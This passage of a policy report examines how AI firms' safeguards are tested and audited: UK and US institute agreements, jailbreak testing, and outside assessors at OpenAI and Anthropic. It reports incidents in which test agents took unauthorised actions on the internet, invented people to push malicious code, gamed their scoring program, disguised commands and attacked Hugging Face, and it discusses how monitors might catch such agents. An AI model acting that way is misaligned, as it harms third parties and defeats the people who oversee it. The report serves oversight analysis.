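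Firms would assess the effectiveness of their own safety measures, and the standard disclosures don't cover cases that a firm considered and decided not to report. The Commission could ask for those separately. Its inspectors could demand any document or information they thought necessary, and could enter premises with a warrant or consent, including remotely through a computer connection. A firm that misled them would risk a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Western Standard's *Liberals table bill banning social media accounts for children under 16*. Enforcing a Canadian warrant against computers in California might still be difficult, but a fine that large would give OpenAI a reason to cooperate that the Institute can't offer.

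Under a less conspicuous clause, employees could write to the Commission about their firm's safety measures and ask it to keep their identity confidential. This might have mattered in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the OpenAI staff who wanted to alert the police in June 2025 had no Canadian regulator for chatbot safety to turn to.

None of this is in force. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that on 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and go through the Senate. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* reported that the government expects to need 18 months after the bill passes to set up the regulator, so even if it passes in spring 2027, the Commission may not be working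 until late 2028.

### The privacy of the people in the files

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot users to the police could harm privacy. He said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw little difference with a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that the comparison fails because chatbots are persuasive and tend to agree with their users. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that vague duties and large fines will push firms to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. Under Bill C-34, firms need not search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can hardly interrupt a user who threatens someone unless software is checking what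 the user writes.

These objections are mainly about how many people firms report, and they are weaker objections to letting an examiner check how firms decide whom to report. The Institute could ask OpenAI how many cases reached final review, what share of them it referred to police and when it changed its thresholds, without seeing any conversations.

Checking reviewers' judgment is more intrusive, because someone has to read what users wrote. OpenAI's staff have already read these conversations, but having the government read them too is a further intrusion on a person who has committed no crime. Reading a few hundred closed cases on OpenAI's premises, with names removed, would probably be enough, provided the examiners could not pass them to the police except in an emergency. Removing names gives only partial protection, because people tell chatbots a great deal about their lives and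 could still be identified.

Such a check could also protect users from being wrongly reported to police. Public attention since February has been on the person OpenAI failed to report, which gives the company a strong incentive to report more people. Some of the 200 or more referrals last quarter may well have concerned people who posed no threat, such as novelists or teenagers making dark jokes. OpenAI has published nothing that would show how many did.

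## Safeguard testing by agreement in the UK and the US

Like the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK AISI and US CAISI cannot make a firm show them anything. But by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were letting both of them attack unreleased filters, work with versions that had safeguards switched off, and learn how the safeguards were built. UK AISI and US CAISI reported much of what they found directly to the firms' engineers so they could fix the problems.

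### The agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to new models before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced at the time that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the firms. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, which meant that all five major American developers had done so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government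 test AI models*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which US CAISI evaluates models before release and can study them afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from across government may take part, in classified facilities if necessary. By May 2026 US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The announcement mentions no rule on who may publish the results, how long before a launch a firm must hand over a model, or what happens if a firm withdraws.

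UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also has agreements with both firms. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaboration as a way to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers strengthen their systems. It doesn't include the terms of the agreements.

The two institutes' actions are the clearest evidence on who may publish. For its first two years, UK AISI shared results mainly within government and with the companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published overall findings from tests of more than 30 models. The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety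 rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

US CAISI has become more secretive. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that on 3 August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

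### What the firms handed over

The best-documented example of this kind of testing is the work that Anthropic and OpenAI each did with the UK and US institutes. Both firms described it on 12 September 2025, Anthropic in a post on the collaboration and OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes referred readers to these posts and added little detail, so most of what the public knows about the work is evidence the firms disclosed themselves.

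| | OpenAI with US CAISI | OpenAI with UK AISI | Anthropic with both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and stop jailbreaks |
| Versions | Early access, then the released product | Unreleased prototypes; models with some guardrails removed; set-ups with chosen safeguards off | Unreleased prototypes; models ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
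| Inside information | Enough early access to work out how the system was built | Internal policy on biological misuse; the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Architecture, known weaknesses, detailed content rules and classifier scores |
| Contact | Testers reported flaws immediately | Meetings about once a week | Daily at critical times |

This inside information, which ordinary users don't get, saves testers a great deal of time. Anthropic's classifier scores helped the institutes refine their attacks, and its list of known weaknesses let them focus on the parts most likely to fail.

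The firms' accounts don't mention access to real users' conversations, reviewers' decisions or the time a flag waits for attention.

### Testing and repair

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would test them again. In response to the results, OpenAI built special configurations that let the testers examine one component at a time.

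UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product's software and others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Some weaknesses were in the product's settings, which let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier alone would probably have missed these, because even a perfect classifier can't block messages it never receives.

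US CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its team first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because other protections blocked the way they would be used. After further work, the team built an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of US CAISI's report. In a shorter engagement, US CAISI might well have recorded both flaws as harmless.

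Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that the institutes found in its classifiers, including their vulnerability to false claims of human review. It restructured its safeguards in response to another finding, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack. It was still making improvements based on the most recent finding when it published its account.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger by the end of the exercise. Developing a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, so a real attacker would probably be banned. This is plausible, but the exercise didn't test it, because OpenAI had switched off account bans to let the testers keep working. Whether a real attacker would be stopped depends on how quickly OpenAI acts on the flags, and on whether it notices when someone it has banned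 opens another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

### The UK tests of July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a different kind of test, measuring what models could do without their usual filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking.

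In 10 of the 122 runs, the models went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real harm from any of the runs.

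Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so 9 in 43 shouldn't be read as the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves.

In some runs, the test also had faulty instructions that made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

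Anthropic replied that UK AISI's settings didn't match its standard production models and that the normal layers of protection were off, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported. OpenAI said the conditions didn't represent everyday use. UK AISI had made the same point in its report. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the tested versions weren't available to the public.

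The main disagreement was about how much the behaviour mattered. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thought that talk of rogue AI obscured the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, was more worried. He pointed out that models from several developers had behaved in similar ways, although preventing this is worth billions of dollars to the firms (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

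### What a test without safeguards can show

Testing a model with its filters off shows what it may do without them. This is useful because filters miss things, but it reveals little about how many harmful actions would get past the complete system. Suppose a model oversteps in 20 of 100 unfiltered runs. If the filters would have stopped 18 of those, two remain, and if they would have stopped only 10, ten remain. UK AISI's test gave information about how often the model overstepped without filters, but not about how many of those cases the filters would have stopped.

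The missing filters might not have helped much with the most serious case. A cyber classifier might have blocked the malicious code, but the messages urging the maintainer to accept it could have looked like ordinary discussion of a software change. To find out, UK AISI would have to repeat the challenge with the filters on, preferably in a closed simulation of the internet. Even then, the test would not show how quickly Anthropic's staff would have noticed.

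The firms' reply is correct about ordinary users, but some other people run models with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved organisations in September 2026, has relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic has also said it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards on its released models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic referred to three earlier incidents in which its models entered real computer systems from an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment. In such settings, safety depends more on the model's own restraint and on whoever is watching it.

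The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI acknowledged that it had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, since an examiner needs its own safeguards when a firm lets it switch off the firm's.

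UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum, they agreed that newer models overstepped far less often. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test. Although UK AISI depends on Anthropic for access, it was evidently free to publicly question the explanation more flattering to the company.

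### When a firm holds a model back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro reported that this was the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving UK AISI out.

Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy still left UK AISI some early access, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, only a few days before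 Mythos 5.1 came out.

The British government had little recourse. Hersey (2025) noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook obliges developers to share their models for evaluation. British officials privately complained of protectionism, while the Cabinet Office publicly stressed that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. A body that depends on a firm's goodwill for access to future models has a strong reason to soften any criticism of earlier ones.

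US CAISI has no permanent basis in law either, but it is part of a government that has other ways to pressure American firms. In June 2026 the US temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which effectively barred foreign users from both. An American developer therefore has more to lose by refusing the US government than by refusing the UK government.

### Arguments for and against

Voluntary testing has practical advantages. The institutes found weaknesses while engineers could still change the product, and at least one repair took a single working day. Firms may also be more candid with an examiner that can't punish them. OpenAI refused to let Canada's privacy commissioners examine its systems, but gave UK AISI prototypes and internal policies and turned off safeguards at its request. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, since the commissioners were investigating OpenAI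 and UK AISI was offering it free expert help. But Anthropic seems unlikely to volunteer a list of known weaknesses to an agency that could fine it for them.

The institutes have defended the arrangement. UK AISI credited the success of its evaluations to the in-depth access the firms gave it. Chris Fall, then director of US CAISI, said in NIST's May 2026 announcement that the agreements helped CAISI expand its work "in the public interest at a critical moment".

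The main weakness of testing by agreement is that a firm can limit what the institutes examine. The 2025 work covered biological misuse, jailbreaks and computer security, where the firms and the two governments largely want the same thing. The published accounts include no tests of alerts to parents or of decisions to call the police. This omission may be partly the institutes' own choice, because both concentrate on national security, but a good result in their tests is still no evidence about those safeguards.

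Firms also control the timing. The public announcements set no minimum period for testing, and an institute that receives a model a few days before launch can't repeat the months of testing and repair that OpenAI's biological safeguards went through. Because the firms wrote the accounts of the 2025 work, readers can't tell how many weaknesses remained when the products went on sale.

Some critics think the firms cooperate for political reasons. Hersey described voluntary testing as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* does call for a single national regime in the US. But it also calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger US CAISI, which a firm that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to request.

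For now US CAISI is poorly placed to take on that role. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and it has no permanent director. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that the White House might tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, which outsiders would find hard to detect while the centre publishes nothing.

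## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, about two weeks before AI agents overstepped in UK AISI's tests, OpenAI lost control of its own hacking test. Agents that it meant to keep offline and separate from one another got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected the agents to it. California has since sued the company over this and other incidents, and the European Commission has reportedly questioned it about its testing.

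### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let three outside assessors examine what its agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, so they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the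 program that scored them.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had worked together or hidden what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the subjects that would probably interest a regulator most, namely the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered neither the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May nor their takeover of part of OpenAI's research systems between 13 and 19 July.

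The evidence improved considerably over the three visits. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can easily miss agents that read the message board but declined to take part. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it had found with a simple search for the board's location. The investigators then drew 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, they thought they could see only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

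This was a good way to test evidence that a firm had selected. If OpenAI had left out an important agent, that agent's messages would probably still have been on the board. But the check couldn't reveal activity missing from both records, and OpenAI supplied both. The investigators could ask for more data but had no direct access to the systems that held it. They also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

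The agents had interfered with the records too. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting its transcript afterwards. But they couldn't rule out that some messages on the message board had changed, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it.

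Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even one million tokens is perhaps 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked the results, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

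These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often accepted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed any. A model from another developer would at least not have taken part in the attack, though it might have made similar mistakes.

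OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators confirmed that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also admitted that they worried the report might discourage firms from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages the worry changed.

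### OpenAI's claim about its monitoring

On 26 August, the day the investigators published, OpenAI released its own technical report. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims. OpenAI wrote in it that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In this kind of monitoring, software reads what an agent writes as it reasons and acts, and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. OpenAI hadn't been running these monitors on the hacking tests.

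The claim's timing is plausible. By OpenAI's timeline, the first message appeared on the board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers about 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert in the first 36 hours would have been early enough to match the claim. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours. If a monitor had only a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and those chances were independent, it would have a 92 per cent chance of flagging at least one. The chances probably weren't independent, because the agents reasoned in similar ways, but the monitor still wouldn't have needed very high recall.

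To verify the claim, an examiner would have to know which version of the monitor OpenAI tested. OpenAI said it used hindsight from its review of the incident to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current monitor includes those improvements, its success on the same transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch something new. The examiner should also run the version OpenAI was using elsewhere in early July, and test both versions on incidents that OpenAI did not use to develop them.

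The examiner would also need reliable times. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their estimates of the rest. Estimates would be enough if the alert came two days before the breach, but perhaps not if it came 25 hours before.

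False alarms are harder to assess from the incident alone. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 harmless runs, staff would have 300 false alarms. The examiner would need the false positive rate on hacking tests in which nothing went wrong, measured at the threshold OpenAI uses for paging staff. That rate could well be higher than in ordinary work, because the agents in these tests are asked to attack software.

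Even a correct alarm might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to agents using a message board in an earlier round of the same hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An examiner could test this by running unannounced drills, preferably at night, and reading records of how staff handled recent alerts.

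### The four assessors

On 12 September, responding to a pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four organisations may receive source code, training data and technical documents, use monitoring systems and talk to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

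The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted much of OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI opens to it | Length and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months; two public reports |
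| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model; samples of its work in training and tests; monitoring records | The first phase covers this one run; a study of OpenAI's monitors still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models; the tests and their results; safety case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
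| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix problems | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and a safety case is a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. To judge the claim about internal use, Apollo will have to consider what OpenAI's monitors may have missed as well as what they flagged.

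Goodfire acts more like a consultant than an auditor, since its main readers work for OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If so, Goodfire has shown some independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to have a client that might buy it.

OpenAI decides in advance which of its employees Apollo may interview. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that Transluce likewise has access only to researchers OpenAI has approved. OpenAI can also withhold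 material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover much of what an assessor needs to see, because almost everything about how OpenAI trains its models is commercially valuable.

Apollo's publication terms are clearly better than those METR (2026) disclosed in June 2026, which required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

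Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for two weeks in October, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report any it found. If the records were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule reduces the risk of publishing a mistaken rumour, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony that no document supports.

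### How far this is from employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx pointed out that an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without checking whether the company has approved them.

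The Hugging Face incident shows why internal messages matter. An assessor could learn from transcripts of the agents' work that they had built a message board. The transcripts couldn't show that staff had noticed the board in June and let the test continue, or that a team had seen warning signs in May but the leaders of the later response hadn't realised their importance. OpenAI disclosed both facts itself. To find a similar failure that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, an assessor would need to read staff's messages to one another or talk to people the company hadn't picked.

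METR's proposal, published in October, was for a wide survey of misaligned behaviour, including how agents might behave in the worst plausible cases. Mother Jones quoted METR's recommendation that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than the proposal. Within the one training run, though, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, which it could do only to a limited extent in the August investigation.

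Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. All three thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators in the summer, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni described assessors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make remaining staff more cautious about what they tell an assessor, even in an approved interview.

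In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request a formal statement about something they learned informally. It also said it had designed the procedures with the assessors' input. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

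This is a reasonable defence of a pilot programme, and no law forced OpenAI to start one. Full access to Slack would expose many private conversations, but OpenAI could let assessors search only messages about particular incidents. The lack of an industry standard is a weaker argument, because Altman had already set a standard for OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

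### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm, and METR reviews parts of them using some non-public material. In March, METR (2026) received a non-public version of a report on the risk of sabotage. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards, and committed to publishing another review if other changes affected its opinion.

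In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, and might do catastrophic damage if it had access to important systems. The estimate covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one for internal use that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

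METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

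A "low" risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not last. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a model attempting something catastrophic is between 1 and 20 per cent, and that nobody can narrow the range. If the model would succeed only once in 100 attempts, the overall risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. If a more capable model would succeed half the time, the risk is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10. The same uncertainty about the model's aims then matters far more. The review came out three months after the date the estimate covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

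Anthropic showed METR some examples that it left out of its public report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report would probably have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons, and it did disclose at least one monitoring problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the report's topics.

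METR could say publicly that the hidden evidence was less favourable, without revealing it. This helps a regulator, who would know what to ask Anthropic for. But METR saw only the examples Anthropic chose to share, and the missing cases could be either more or less worrying.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* described the two-page document's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and a board committee should oversee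 the process and make sure problems are fixed.

On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for some of this. The six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company may therefore have to choose its auditor a month before those standards are set.

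OpenAI said that its assessor programme supports its commitments under the accord, but the work so far only partly matches those commitments. Transluce is examining OpenAI's tests, Goodfire is helping its researchers, and METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour in one training run. Apollo's work on whether OpenAI could detect subversion is closer to what the accord requires. METR's proposed study of the monitors would be closer too, but METR and OpenAI haven't agreed its scope. That study could include the test still needed to check OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face attack.

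The accord leaves most of the important choices to the companies. It doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves, and they choose whom to hire. METR's policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to hire auditors. A paid auditor could have more staff and time than three people with six days, but would also have an incentive to keep the company as a client.

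Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. For now, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. A public authority without a separate legal power to demand an unredacted audit would have to ask the company for it.

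## Regulatory sandboxes and supervised live testing

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm volunteers to develop or test a system under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on terms agreed beforehand. The firm gets advice and, in some schemes, protection from fines. The regulator sees the system at an early stage and, unlike METR or UK AISI, usually has legal powers over the firm.

Financial regulators have used sandboxes since the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who borrowed it from clinical trials. The EU has since written sandboxes into Article 57 of its AI Act, and the FCA has started AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems on real customers. Neither scheme focuses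 on chatbot safeguards, but a firm could in principle test one in either.

### An Article 57 sandbox, step by step

Suppose a company has built a filter that looks for signs that a chatbot user may harm themselves. The filter gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.8, the chatbot shows a helpline number and sends the conversation to a human reviewer. The company wants to try the filter in a sandbox before launch.

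A company starts by applying to join a sandbox. The European Commission adopted common rules for these sandboxes on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. Newmoney's *ΕΕ* reported that applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially. A filter that already runs in a popular chatbot would therefore not qualify unless the company was overhauling it. Small firms get priority and pay nothing. A company that built the chatbot on its own general-purpose model would probably apply to the Commission's AI Office, which may now run its own EU-level sandbox.

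The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57*, an annotated copy of the amended law, the plan sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methods and requirements. This is the most important step for finding out whether the filter works, because Article 57 doesn't list the data an authority must receive. The authority can look for threats the filter missed if the plan requires the company to keep every score, but if it requires only a monthly summary, the authority must again rely on what the company selects.

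During testing, which can involve real users, the authority gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and considers whether the company's safeguards deal with them. It can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a serious risk that the company can't effectively reduce.

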